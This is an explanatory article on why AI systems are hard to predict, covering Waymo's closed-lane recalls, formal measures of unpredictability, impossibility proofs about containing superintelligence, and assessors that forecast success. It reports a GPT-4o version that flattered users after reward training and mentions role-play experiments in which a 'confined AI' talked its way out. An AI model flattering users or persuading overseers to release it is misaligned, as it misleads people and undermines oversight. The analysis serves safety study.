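# Unpredictability of AI systems: its causes, its measurement and its consequences in high-stakes use

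## What it means to call an AI system unpredictable

An AI system is unpredictable to the extent that people cannot tell, before it runs, what it will do or whether it will succeed. The problem mostly concerns machine learning, the method behind nearly all current AI, in which a program works out a system's behaviour from examples instead of engineers writing the rules. Unpredictability matters wherever people must decide in advance whether to rely on such a system.

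On 11 April 2026, a driverless taxi run by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, drove past a ramp closure sign in Phoenix and into a freeway construction zone. Five more such events followed on 19 April, and Waymo restricted freeway driving while it improved the cars' response to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones of a lane closure and into active construction. Waymo reported these events in July to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes them to software that put too much priority on avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The recall covered the driving system on 3,871 vehicles. Waymo began installing new software on 16 June and resumed freeway trips on 25 June.

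The remedy did not prevent similar incidents. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* that at least eight occurred between 1 October and 6 November, and that three more cars entered lanes marked as closed by cones a few days after a further update on 6 November. California barred Waymo from its freeways, and the company halted freeway driving across the country. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), Waymo then filed another recall while still working on the remedy. Waymo said it knew of no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events.

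These numbers do not give a failure rate, because the July filing lists only the closures that cars drove into. Waymo's cars may well handle nearly all closures correctly. But the company owned every car, had the software and the driving records, and had known since April what kind of place caused the problem, and it still put the cars back on the freeway with a fix that turned out to be inadequate.

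### Where the behaviour comes from

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. To train it, developers give it an example, such as a photograph of a road, and compare its output with the right answer, such as a list of the objects in the photograph. An algorithm then changes every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. After many millions of repetitions, the errors on the examples are small. The final values are whatever combination happened to do well on the examples. No one chooses them, and the finished model contains no written rule such as "cones close a lane".

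A model could score well on its training examples by memorising them, so developers hold some examples back and test the trained model on those. A good score on the held-out examples is evidence only of how the model will handle new cases of the same kind, because they normally come from the same collection as the training examples. Researchers call it a distribution shift when the cases a system handles in use differ from those in training or testing. For example, if a self-driving car passes its tests on dry roads in Arizona and is then used in a Minnesota winter, its test score no longer guarantees that it will drive well.

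Language models, the systems behind chatbots, add an element of chance. Such a model takes in a text and computes a probability for every word or piece of a word that might come next. A program then draws one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Suppose that after "take the tablets with" the model gives "water" a probability of 0.6 and "food" 0.3. Out of ten answers, about six will continue with "water" and three with "food". Because each draw depends on the words already drawn, one different word early on can change the rest of the answer.

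Developers then train the model further with rewards, which make it more likely to give the kinds of answer that human raters or automatic graders score highly. This stage can produce unintended habits. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes how the company's models, starting with GPT-5.1, increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. No failing test pointed to a cause, but OpenAI eventually traced the habit in part to the training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, in which it had unknowingly given certain high rewards.

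In 2025 OpenAI released a version of its GPT-4o model without catching how much it flattered users. OpenAI wrote that its offline evaluations had "generally looked good" and that the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Users' approval was a poor test for this fault, because a flattering model can please the people trying it out. The company believed that its changes, taken together, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding the flattery in check. It also believed that user feedback had probably made the problem worse, since people sometimes favour an agreeable answer.

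### Inaccuracy, opacity and randomness

In everyday speech, people confuse unpredictability with several other faults, most commonly inaccuracy. A translation program that returns a blank page for every Finnish text is useless for Finnish, but its users soon learn what to expect. Zhou, Casares and colleagues note in *Predictable artificial intelligence* (2026), a formal treatment of the subject, that a model that always fails is fully predictable. A program that translates 99 sentences in 100 correctly is accurate but unpredictable if its user can't tell which sentence it will get wrong.

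Opacity is also distinct from unpredictability, because a system's behaviour can be hard to predict even when its inner workings are visible. Code and mathematics completely specify a neural network, the type of model behind most modern AI. Nguyen (2026) points out in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* that this should be an advantage over physics, where equations only model the material object. In practice it helps little, because the networks have millions or even trillions of parameters in deeply nested functions, and the data are too messy for clean theorems. Researchers do know some regularities. For instance, more computing power tends to improve performance, and a model retrained on new data forgets old material. Nguyen judges that these regularities typically hold only within closely related settings, unlike gravity, which explains both an apple's fall and the Moon's orbit.

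It is also common to predict what a system will do without understanding how it works. A passenger who knows nothing about a car's software may still judge quite well, from the weather and the road, whether it will arrive safely. Explaining a failure afterwards is also different from predicting it. By July Waymo could explain why its cars had entered the Bay Area construction zone in May, but cars entered closed lanes again in October.

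A chatbot with some randomness in its output may word its answer differently every time and still always name Paris as the capital of France. A chess program can work without any randomness, playing the same move whenever the same position comes up, yet a weak player will still fail to foresee its moves, though he or she can foresee the result. A passage that HackerNoon reproduces in an article on the unpredictability of AI describes this as a "weird balance" between actions that nobody can predict and outcomes that anybody can.

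### Two definitions

Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, define predictability by how well people can answer the question "what will an AI system do?" Their definition covers both correct and incorrect outcomes, and it concerns what people can foresee at the time of deployment, not whether the outcome follows logically from the way the system works. Writing with security agencies in mind, they argue that even a system free of design errors may produce results that are formally correct but unwanted and impossible to foresee at deployment. For example, a car told to take the shortest way home might follow the instruction exactly but choose a winding road that makes its passenger sick.

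This is a good statement of the problem, but it leaves open who is doing the foreseeing and with what information, and it does not yield a number. Zhou and colleagues supply both. They also change the target from what the system will do to whether the result will be valid, meaning acceptable by some stated measure such as correctness or safety. Their definition of unpredictability, Q, is:

Q(p, E, F_b) = min over p̂ in F_b of 𝔼[ S( p̂(V | i, s, u), v ) ]

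The symbols stand for the following.

- i is one case (a single journey, a single question), s is the system and u is the user. E is the mix of such combinations that occurs in the setting of interest.
- V is validity, and v is the value it actually takes in a given case. In the simplest version v is 1 for success and 0 for failure.
- p is the true probability of each value of V, given the case, the system and the user. p̂ (read "p-hat") is a predictor's estimate of that probability.
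- F_b is the family of predictors that somebody could train and run within a budget b.
- S is a penalty for the gap between forecast and result. The sign 𝔼 means the average of that penalty over all the cases in E, and "min" picks out the predictor with the lowest average.

Q is the average error of the best predictor the budget allows. A Q of zero means that its predictions are perfect.

The penalty must give forecasters no reason to misreport their estimates, so on average it must be lowest only when the forecast equals the true probability. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, has this property.

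Suppose two cars each complete 70% of their trips. The first car's failures are unrelated to anything a forecaster could check, so the best available forecast for every trip is a 0.7 chance of success. The squared-error penalty is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 on the 70% of trips that succeed and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 on the 30% that fail, which gives an average of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. The second car fails on every foggy trip and no others, and 30% of its trips are foggy. A forecaster who can see the weather forecasts 1 on clear days and 0 on foggy ones, is right every time, and has an average penalty of 0.

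The two cars have the same success rate. The owner of the car that fails only in fog can avoid every failure by not driving it on foggy mornings, but the owner of the car that fails at random can only expect three trips in ten to fail, without knowing which.

A forecaster shut in a windowless room would also score 0.21 on the fog car, since 0.7 would again be the best available forecast. Unpredictability in this sense is a property of a system, a setting and a class of predictors together, so it makes little sense to quote a Q for a car alone. Most real forecasters have partial information about the conditions. Suppose the owner relies on a weather report that is right nine times in ten, on foggy and clear days alike. The best possible score is then about 0.08.

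Zhou and colleagues make the same point with six imaginary cars that have equal success rates. For two of them, a single feature (how winding the road is, or how foggy) is enough to forecast success well. Two others require both features, and no simple formula using only those features works for the last two. The mix of cases also matters. One person may ask a chatbot questions on which its errors follow a simple pattern, and another person may not, so the same chatbot can have a different Q for each of them.

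The fog car has real counterparts. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an empty Waymo car that came upon a flooded, impassable stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit on 20 April. A dispatcher can often learn about flooding before sending a car. Construction closures seemed to belong to the same class, and many follow a published schedule, but Waymo could not tell from the type of hazard whether its revised software would cope.

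### Uncertainty that information can remove

The arithmetic of the random car separates two sorts of uncertainty. If the forecaster says f on every trip, the average penalty works out as

0.7(f − 1)² + 0.3f² = (f − 0.7)² + 0.21

The first term on the right comes from the forecaster's ignorance. It is 0.09 for a forecaster who thinks the car never fails and predicts 1, 0.04 for one who has no idea and predicts 0.5, and zero for one who has studied the records and predicts 0.7. Uncertainty that better information or a better model would reduce is called epistemic. The other term stays at 0.21 whatever the forecaster learns, and uncertainty that no further information would remove is called aleatoric.

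Outside textbook examples, chance is hard to distinguish from an undiscovered cause. The random car might have a loose cable that disconnects on certain bumps, so that its failures look random only to people who have not checked the road surface. A car could score 0.21 because its failures are governed by chance or because nobody has found their cause yet. Q also mixes the two, because a limited budget may rule out the predictor that would have found the cable. Zhou and colleagues observe that if a setting involved no chance and every computable predictor were allowed, Q could approach zero with enough data and time, though finding the perfect predictor would be intractable in practice.

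Q can also be low simply because failures are rare, which matters in high-stakes use. A car that fails at random on one trip in a thousand has a Q of 0.001 × 0.999, or just under 0.001, compared with 0.21 for the first car, yet its passengers have no more warning of a bad trip. It is fairer to compare Q with the score of someone who knows only the overall success rate. Checking the weather lowers that score from 0.21 to 0 for the fog car, but no observation improves it for either of the randomly failing cars. Forecasts for those two cars are well calibrated, in that the stated probability matches the actual rate, but they do not discriminate between good trips and bad ones.

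### Actions, single cases and averages

Much of the disagreement about whether AI is predictable comes from people trying to predict different things. One person may want to predict each action, such as every turn of a self-driving car's steering wheel or every word of an answer. Another may want to predict whether a single case will succeed, and a third may want to predict an average, such as the share of trips that a fleet of self-driving cars will complete this year.

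An AI system's actions are usually the hardest thing to predict. A self-driving car's braking depends on what other drivers and pedestrians do, and Zhou and colleagues consider it neither possible nor necessary to foresee every movement. Predicting the exact output would often defeat the purpose of using the system, since people ask a language model for a wedding speech because they don't already have the text. Whether a car trip ends safely is a less detailed question, and Zhou and colleagues expect it to be easier to predict, though chance events such as another driver swerving can still affect the outcome.

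A system's success can also be harder to predict than its actions, even when its behaviour is simple. The actions of a spam filter that lets every message through are perfectly predictable, but predicting which of its decisions will be wrong requires identifying the spam, which is the task the filter was meant to perform.

Averages are often the easiest thing to predict. There is about a 95% chance that the random car will complete between roughly 670 and 730 of 1,000 trips. An insurer could use that range, but a passenger deciding whether to get in knows only that the trip has a 70% chance of success. But an average can change when the mix of cases changes. If 60% of next month's trips are in fog, the fog car's success rate drops to 40%, while the random car's stays at 70%. The fog car is easier to predict trip by trip, but its average is less stable, and a forecaster who knew only last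 month's figure would badly overestimate it.

Researchers have developed three views of the problem around these different targets. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that people cannot, even in principle, accurately predict the decisions of an AI smarter than they are. Zhou and colleagues hold that a system's successes and failures can be predictable even when its actions are not, so a separate predictor (an assessor) could identify the cases in which the system is fit for use (its operating range). Others take an engineering approach and argue that developers must measure and build in reliability separately from capability, because a more capable system is not automatically more dependable. They disagree about whether developers can remove variation between runs, whether tests reveal how a system will behave in new situations, whether more capable models fail more predictably,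 and whether anyone can forecast rare failures.

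## The case that advanced AI cannot be predicted even in principle

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, sets a demanding standard for prediction. He calls a system unpredictable if people cannot "precisely and consistently predict" the specific actions it will take, even when they know its final goals. By that standard, a forecaster who is right about 99 actions in 100 has failed. He then argues that every superintelligence, meaning a system smarter than any person, must be unpredictable. His proof assumes the opposite and derives a contradiction:

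1. Suppose that a person could accurately predict all of a superintelligence's decisions.
2. That person could make the same decisions, simply by doing whatever he or she predicted the system would do.
3. Anyone who can make the same decisions as the superintelligence is as smart as it is.
4. By definition no person is that smart, so nobody can predict all of its decisions.

Chess makes the reasoning plausible. In 1997, IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia covering AI alignment, points out that anyone who could predict each of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as Deep Blue by making them. Its programmers therefore had to give up predicting its moves to build a better player than themselves. Yampolskiy adds that the developers of AlphaZero, a later program that mastered Go, likewise could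 not predict its moves and knew only that it would try to win.

### Does predicting a choice require the ability to find it?

The step from predicting to deciding is sound, but much depends on how the person makes the prediction. Someone with a copy of a chess program on a laptop can predict every move of the original without being able to find one good move unaided (if both copies calculate identically, which rounding errors can prevent). The person and the laptop together play as well as the program, but this is consistent with the definition of superintelligence, which compares the system with people who have no copy of it. The proof applies only to people forecasting alone, whereas Zhou and colleagues' measure of unpredictability allows any forecasting software that fits the budget.

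Speed also matters. Suppose a chess program examines 100 million positions before each move. A person could follow its instructions with pencil and paper and arrive at the same move, but this would take more than three years at one position a second, and few people would call that person a grandmaster.

The proof also establishes only that each forecaster will fail to predict at least one decision. It does not show how many decisions each will miss or whether any of them matters for safety. Arbital notes that superhuman play may be impossible in a very simple, closed domain, because people may already know the best moves. Yampolskiy (2020) similarly grants in *On Controllability of AI* that people can fully verify an unchanging tic-tac-toe program by checking its source code. He concentrates on the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself.

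He also says that statistical prediction can do better than chance. In *Impossibility Results in AI*, a survey of such proofs, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) concede that this proof relies on an unstated definition of superhuman intelligence. They add that it does not rule out imperfect predictions that are precise enough to use, and they ask how much predictability would be sufficient.

The laptop example leaves open whether better tools could always make prediction possible. A stronger version of the view therefore relies on theorems about what any program can determine about other programs, however powerful the computer.

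### Questions that no program can always answer

A small program asks its user for a positive whole number. If the number is even, the program halves it. If the number is odd, the program triples it and adds one. It repeats this until it reaches 1, and then it deletes the user's files. Starting from 6, it goes through 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4 and 2 to 1, so it deletes the files after eight steps. Starting from 27, it takes 111 steps and climbs as high as 9,232.

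Anyone can check these two cases by running the program without its last instruction. But to know whether the program deletes the files for every number a user could enter, one must know whether every starting number leads to 1, which mathematicians tried for decades to determine without success. Running the program settles a case only if the program stops, and if it is still running after a billion steps, it may stop at the next step or never.

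In the 1930s Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose such a checker existed. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of the answer, looping forever if the checker outputs "stops" and stopping if it outputs "runs forever". The checker would be wrong about this program, so it cannot exist.

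It is also impossible to predict in general whether a program will delete files. If any other program that leaves the files alone replaces the arithmetic in the small program, the files will be deleted exactly if that other program stops. A checker that always predicted the deletion correctly would therefore solve Turing's problem too. Henry Rice generalised the result in 1953. His theorem states that, for any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. The theorem does not cover properties of the code itself, such as its length, which can be found by counting the lines.

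Yampolskiy also cites Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility. A process is computationally irreducible if the only way to learn what it will do is to work through every step. A forecaster can still run a copy of the process, but needs a faster machine to get the forecast before the event.

In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld tested how much computational irreducibility limits prediction. They studied cellular automata, which are rows of cells that all update together by a fixed rule, based on each cell's own state and its neighbours' states. They replaced the detailed description with a coarser one and looked for a rule that governed the coarse version. Even irreducible automata, they found, can be predictable at this level. The same may be true of an AI system. Its exact words might be impossible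 to predict without running it, while its chance of being correct follows a simple pattern. Researchers have to study a particular system to find out whether it has such a pattern.

### Containing a superintelligence

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) apply these ideas to containment, which means stopping a superintelligence from taking actions in the world that would harm people. They imagine a checker, Harm(R, D), that decides whether program R will harm humans when given data D, and a control program that blocks R if the answer is yes.

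They show that no such checker can always be right by constructing a program called HaltHarm, which runs an arbitrary program T on an input I and then carries out a harmful action. T has no contact with the outside world, so HaltHarm harms people if and only if T stops. A perfect harm checker would therefore solve Turing's halting problem.

This establishes the result for programs in general. To extend it to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent system must be able to simulate any program on any input, and that its language includes at least one harmful operation. They conclude that containment is incomputable. They acknowledge that approximate methods may still work, with an error rate that is "arbitrarily small, yet positive". They also note that people use smartphones every day without proof that opening an app won't set off a nuclear war, but they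 think it is not obvious that the same practical confidence would be justified for a superintelligence.

Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, objects that Rice's theorem covers what a program computes but not how it computes it. Fox thinks people would judge a chatbot less intelligent if it took a year over each reply, even if its replies were identical to those of a fast one. Containment may also depend on the process. A machine could write a secret into its memory, erase it and then produce a harmless output, but anybody watching the memory would have learned the secret. Any property that includes a limit on running time also falls outside the theorem, because a programmer can add useless loops that break the limit and leave the outputs unchanged. Fox concludes that Rice's theorem does not in general settle whether a checker could recognise intelligent,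 contained or moral machines.

He accepts that the theorem applies if containment means only that outputs are harmless, which is how he reads Alfonseca and colleagues. He also doesn't show that containment is decidable. He proves that some properties that Rice's theorem doesn't cover are undecidable too, and he suspects that containment is one of them. Part of his evidence is a series of five role-playing experiments in which the AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky played a confined AI and talked his way out three times. Those results suggest that containment is difficult in practice, but they don't show that it is undecidable.

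### Proofs about one program

*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI* uses theorems by Turing and the logician Kurt Gödel to argue that sufficiently powerful AI models will behave in irreducible and unpredictable ways. But a theorem about all programs doesn't by itself show that any particular program is unpredictable. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, gives the example of an easily predicted program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then ends. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but there are many proofs of Pythagoras' theorem.

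CSER also disputes the assumption about simulating any program. Engineers could design a very capable AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines, since the problems people want it to solve are not arbitrary. People can in principle carry out any program with pencil and paper too, but they choose their calculations for reasons. This is a good answer to the claim that containment is impossible whatever the design, but it doesn't make any existing AI easy to predict. CSER itself warns that complex programs may still have unintended consequences.

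Work on the busy beaver problem, which Alfonseca and colleagues used to illustrate the difficulty, has since shown how far proofs about individual programs can go. The problem concerns Turing machines, a very simple model of a computer. One version asks for the largest number of steps a machine with n internal states can take, starting from a blank tape, before it stops. No program can calculate the answer for every n. In 2021 Alfonseca and colleagues reported that about 40 five-state machines probably ran forever but that nobody had proved it.

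*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) proves whether each of 181,385,789 five-state machines stops. The longest run that ends takes 47,176,870 steps. An online collaboration completed the proof in July 2024, after two years of work, and carried it out in Coq, a program that checks every logical step.

*Turing machines deciders, part I* (Blanchard, Deka and colleagues, 2025) describes some of the collaboration's tools. Each tool recognises a particular kind of endless behaviour and can answer "unknown" as well as "halts" or "doesn't halt". Turing's and Rice's results rule out a checker that always gives a correct yes or no, but they allow one that sometimes answers "unknown". A safety checker could work this way, approving only the systems it can prove safe and rejecting all others, including some that are harmless. But such proofs may be very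 hard to produce. The collaboration's result was the first new busy beaver value in over 40 years, and it concerned machines with only five states, which are minute compared with an AI model.

### Systems built to halt

Another way to avoid the limits in the theorems is to design systems that always stop. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, note that ordinary neural networks already do. A network without loops performs a fixed number of additions, multiplications and other simple operations between input and output. If its input is L bits long, there are 2^L possible inputs, so a checker could in principle try them all and check each output against a rule for which outputs are acceptable.

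In practice, an AI system has far too many possible inputs to test them all. A 40-character message, at eight bits per character, has 320 bits and therefore about 2 × 10⁹⁶ possible forms, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms.

Chatbots run the model in a loop, and it might never produce the marker that ends its answer, so operators set a maximum number of steps. An agent could also run forever, because an outer program calls the model repeatedly to plan and act. Melo and colleagues propose limiting this outer loop too, for example with a counter that forces the whole system to stop.

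Melo and colleagues also suggest a filter that tests every output against the rule and substitutes a harmless stock reply if the output fails. This guarantees acceptable outputs without anyone having to predict the model's behaviour, but they recognise that writing the rule is the main difficulty. It is easy to write a rule that rejects illegal chess moves, but much harder to write one that rejects all harmful medical advice.

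Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that the problem remains even for finite systems that always halt. He agrees that exhaustive search would decide whether one fixed finite system is safe, but most computer scientists expect that no efficient method exists for the worst case. He compares the search to chess, which has a finite number of positions (about 10⁴⁴) but far too many to search completely. He also uses a 1950 theorem by Boris Trakhtenbrot to show that no algorithm can certify safety for all possible finite configurations at once.

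Developers of an AI whose parameters stay fixed after release do not need the universal certificate, because they want a guarantee only for that system on the hardware they use. Gumbau Mezquita replies that a self-improving AI would need one, since it might turn itself into many different configurations. He proves that, for some rules of self-modification, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the next change will alter its safety status. He infers that only a system that has stopped changing what it computes can have a lasting certificate.

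That inference goes too far, because it again treats a result about programs in general as if it applied to each program. Suppose a program prints 14 and then repeatedly rewrites itself to print the next whole number. What it computes keeps changing, but it is easy to prove that it will never print 13. The program is not a general intelligence, but it shows that constant change does not by itself rule out a permanent guarantee. Whether anyone can build a powerful self-improving AI whose changes are this easy to reason about is an open engineering problem.

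### Predicting the winner without the moves

In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2008) imagines Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell their styles apart, so in any given position he would guess the same move for both. Yet he confidently expects Kasparov to win. He compares this to a friend driving him to the airport in an unfamiliar city, where he can predict that they will arrive but not which turns the friend will take.

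As a system becomes more intelligent, people become less confident about its exact actions and more confident about the outcome. Arbital calls this Vingean uncertainty, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, whose editor rejected a story about a superhuman mind, saying that nobody could write it.

Arbital illustrates the idea with an imaginary chess player called RandomBlue. Suppose that Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and an observer, having no idea which it will choose, gives each a probability of 5%. RandomBlue picks its moves at random, using the observer's probabilities for Deep Blue. The observer therefore makes the same forecast of the next move for both players, but expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. A surprising move by Deep Blue is probably a good one that the observer missed, while a surprising move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

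Even a simple system can produce a predictable outcome through unpredictable actions. A reader commenting on Yudkowsky's essay gives the example of a thermostat set to 20°C. Nobody can say when it will switch the heating on, because that depends on the weather and the number of people in the room, but the temperature is easy to predict.

All these forecasts depend on knowing the system's goal. Yudkowsky says he can predict the result of Kasparov's game because he knows Kasparov's goals, and that he must also know that his friend wants him to catch the flight. If Kasparov had taken a bribe to lose, his skill would help him lose convincingly. A forecaster who gave him a 0.95 chance of winning would then have a squared error of 0.90, compared with 0.25 for someone who knew nothing about chess and said 0.5. Greater skill in the system improves a forecast if the forecaster is right about the goal,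 but can make it much worse otherwise.

Deep Blue's programmers knew the criterion it used to choose its moves. Developers of machine-learning systems don't directly choose what a system learns to pursue, as OpenAI discovered when one of its models learned to flatter users. Past behaviour is also an uncertain guide to future behaviour, because systems with different aims can behave the same way up to a given point.

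Someone who correctly identifies a system's goal may still be unable to predict how it will pursue that goal, and this is probably the best argument for Yampolskiy's concern with specific actions. He writes that every desirable state can be reached by infinitely many paths, most of them unsafe or otherwise undesirable. The friend might get to the airport on time by running red lights. This hardly matters in chess, because no legal move injures anyone, but few practical tasks have rules that prevent harm in this way.

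### What this means for systems in use now

Most AI models in use now do not meet the conditions of the impossibility proofs. A released language model typically has fixed parameters and a limit on the length of its answers, so for any input its operator can run a copy and get the answer or, if there is randomness, a sample of likely answers. Prediction is still hard in practice because there are too many possible inputs to try, nobody knows which ones will come up, and there is seldom an exact rule for what counts as harm. Agents that write and run their own code come closer to meeting the proofs' conditions, although their operators can still limit how long they run.

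The proofs are also compatible with any error rate above zero, so Rice's theorem holds whether the best available forecaster is wrong about one case in ten or one in a billion. A hospital deciding whether to rely on a diagnostic system needs to know which rate is closer to the truth, and it can find out only by comparing forecasts with results.

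## The case for predicting success and safety instead of every action

Passengers in a self-driving car care about arriving safely, not about each lane change. Zhou and colleagues therefore argue that developers should aim for systems whose successes and failures people can foresee.

Software engineers sometimes try to prove that a program will always work correctly. Zhou and colleagues consider such proofs infeasible for many AI systems, partly because a general-purpose chatbot has no complete specification to check it against. Machine-learning researchers usually aim for a high average score instead, but an average doesn't help much in deciding about a single trip.

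Zhou and colleagues go further and say developers should put predictability ahead of performance. One of their examples comes from the Animal AI Olympics, a competition in which AI agents had to reach rewards in a simulated environment. The agent Sparklemotion succeeded more often than the agent Juohmaru, but its results were much harder to predict, so they suggest Juohmaru could be the better choice. Whether that is right depends on how much harm a failure does and how many failures the user can avoid.

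### Choosing when to use a system

Suppose a taxi company receives 1,000 trip requests and has a forecast of each trip's chance of success. The forecast is 0.99 for 500 trips in clear weather, 0.95 for 300 in light rain, 0.8 for 150 in heavy rain and 0.4 for 50 in fog. Suppose also that these forecasts match the true rates.

The company picks a threshold, τ, and accepts only the trips whose forecast reaches it. Those trips make up the car's operating range:

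R(τ) = { e : p̂(success | e) ≥ τ }

Here e is a single case and p̂ is the forecast probability. The table shows what happens as the company raises the threshold.

| Threshold | Trips accepted | Successes | Failures | Success rate | Good trips refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 920 | 80 | 92.0% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 950 | 900 | 50 | 94.7% | 20 |
| 0.9 | 800 | 780 | 20 | 97.5% | 140 |
| 0.98 | 500 | 495 | 5 | 99.0% | 425 |

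Each step makes the service safer but less available. Raising the threshold from 0.9 to 0.98 prevents 15 failures but also turns away 285 passengers who would have arrived safely. Waymo already applies a coarse version of this rule by limiting the areas its cars serve.

The best threshold depends on how bad a failure is compared with how good a success is. Suppose a completed trip is worth 1 unit, a failed trip is worth −c units and a refused trip is worth zero. Accepting a trip with a success probability of p is then worth p − c(1 − p) on average, which is positive when p is greater than c/(1 + c). If a failure is nine times as bad as a success is good, the company should accept trips with a success probability above 0.9. If it is 49 times as bad, the threshold rises to 0.98.

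A rival to this car might complete 95% of its trips and fail without warning on the rest. The forecast chance of success would then be 0.95 for every trip, so the company would have to accept all of the rival's trips or none.

- When a failure costs 1 unit, the rival earns 950 − 50 = 900 units. The predictable car earns 900 − 50 = 850, using a threshold of 0.5.
- When a failure costs 9 units, the rival earns 950 − 450 = 500. The predictable car earns 780 − 180 = 600.
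- When a failure costs 49 units, the rival would lose 1,500 units and has to stay parked. The predictable car still earns 495 − 245 = 250 by driving only in clear weather.

Zhou and colleagues' priority makes sense when failures do serious harm, but it is too strong as a general rule. The calculation also assumes that refusing a trip does no harm. That may be roughly true of a taxi, but a patient waiting for an ambulance in fog can't postpone the trip.

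An overconfident forecaster could make any operating range look safe. Zhou and colleagues therefore also define a stricter version, the validity envelope, which is the largest set of cases in which the average predicted validity is at least ω and the forecaster's average penalty, such as its Brier score, is at most σ. The penalty limit excludes ranges where predicted validity is high but the forecasts are inaccurate.

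### Who makes the forecast

People already make such forecasts informally, for instance when they don't ask a chatbot something because they expect a poor answer. But they often misjudge where AI models fail, so Zhou and colleagues consider using the system's own confidence or a separate assessor instead.

Many machine-learning models compute a probability for each output, which a user can treat as the model's forecast of its own success. This can work well, as in a test that Zhou and colleagues describe of four versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The task was data wrangling, which means converting untidy data into a consistent format. The largest version was right 68.9% of the time on average, so forecasting a 68.9% chance of success for every output would have given a Brier score of about 0.21. The model's own confidence scored better, at 0.096, as did an assessor, at 0.125.

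But the model has to run before it produces a confidence score, which costs money and may be too late if its actions can do harm. The score usually applies to single words or actions, and it does not reliably predict whether a long task will succeed. Further training can also make the score less accurate. Language models had been becoming better calibrated, but training on human preferences significantly worsened their calibration.

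An assessor avoids these problems because it is a separate program. To train one, developers run the system on many cases and record whether it succeeds in each. They describe each case by facts known beforehand, such as the weather and the route. A learning algorithm then finds a rule that turns those facts into a probability of success, and the developers test the rule on cases they held back.

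For the Animal AI agents, a forecaster who knew only the overall success rate would have a Brier score of 0.248. Using each agent's own success rate lowered the score to 0.176. An assessor that also used the reward's size, distance and position along one axis reached 0.154. Most of the improvement came from knowing which agent was running.

Researchers also used the GPT-3 assessor to reject every task with a predicted chance of success below 1%. This avoided 46% of the failures, lost 1.5% of the correct answers, and raised the share of correct results from 55.2% to 69.2%. Out of 1,000 tasks, this means refusing about 206 failures and 8 successes. About 242 of the remaining 786 tasks still fail, so a threshold this low saves money on hopeless tasks but does not make the others safe.

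Somebody has to define success before an assessor can predict it, which is easy for an arithmetic problem but harder for a marketing speech. Zhou and colleagues suggest counting the listeners who buy the product over several months, but this is slow, and sales depend on much besides the speech. A bad measure also makes forecasts misleading. For example, an assessor trained on users' approval would probably have predicted success for the version of GPT-4o that flattered people.

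A yes-or-no measure can also count a spelling mistake and a dangerous drug dose as equal failures. Zhou and colleagues point out that developers can train several assessors for one system, so one might predict correctness and another harm. This is a reasonable solution where developers have enough records of harmful outcomes to train on, but the worst outcomes are usually rare.

### Rating what a task demands

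What to record is fairly obvious for a car trip but much less so for questions to a chatbot, which may be about anything from tax law to poetry. In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) propose describing every question by the abilities and knowledge it demands.

They wrote 18 rubrics, or scoring guides. Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and attention, and five cover areas of knowledge such as the natural sciences. The other two cover other sources of difficulty. Atypicality measures how unlikely the question is to have appeared in textbooks or on the internet, since a model may have memorised a common one. Volume measures how long the task would take a competent person. Ten easy additions are harder to get entirely right than one, even though they require no more mathematical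 skill.

Each rubric runs from 0 (no demand) to 5+, with a description and three example questions for each level. In a well-known puzzle, Sally puts a marble in a basket, and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. To say where Sally will look, one has to understand that she still believes the marble is in the basket. The puzzle might rate 4 for modelling other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

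The team collected 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, which are standard test sets for AI. GPT-4o rated every question on all 18 scales. A nineteenth number, unguessability, is the chance that a guess would be wrong, which is 75% for a multiple-choice question with four options.

To check GPT-4o's ratings, five people rated a sample of the questions using the same rubrics. Their agreement averaged 0.83 on an index where researchers generally regard 0.7 as good. The five then settled on joint ratings, and GPT-4o's agreement with those averaged 0.86. This doesn't prove that the ratings are correct, and Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues say in the study's preprint, *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), that the levels have no ground truth.

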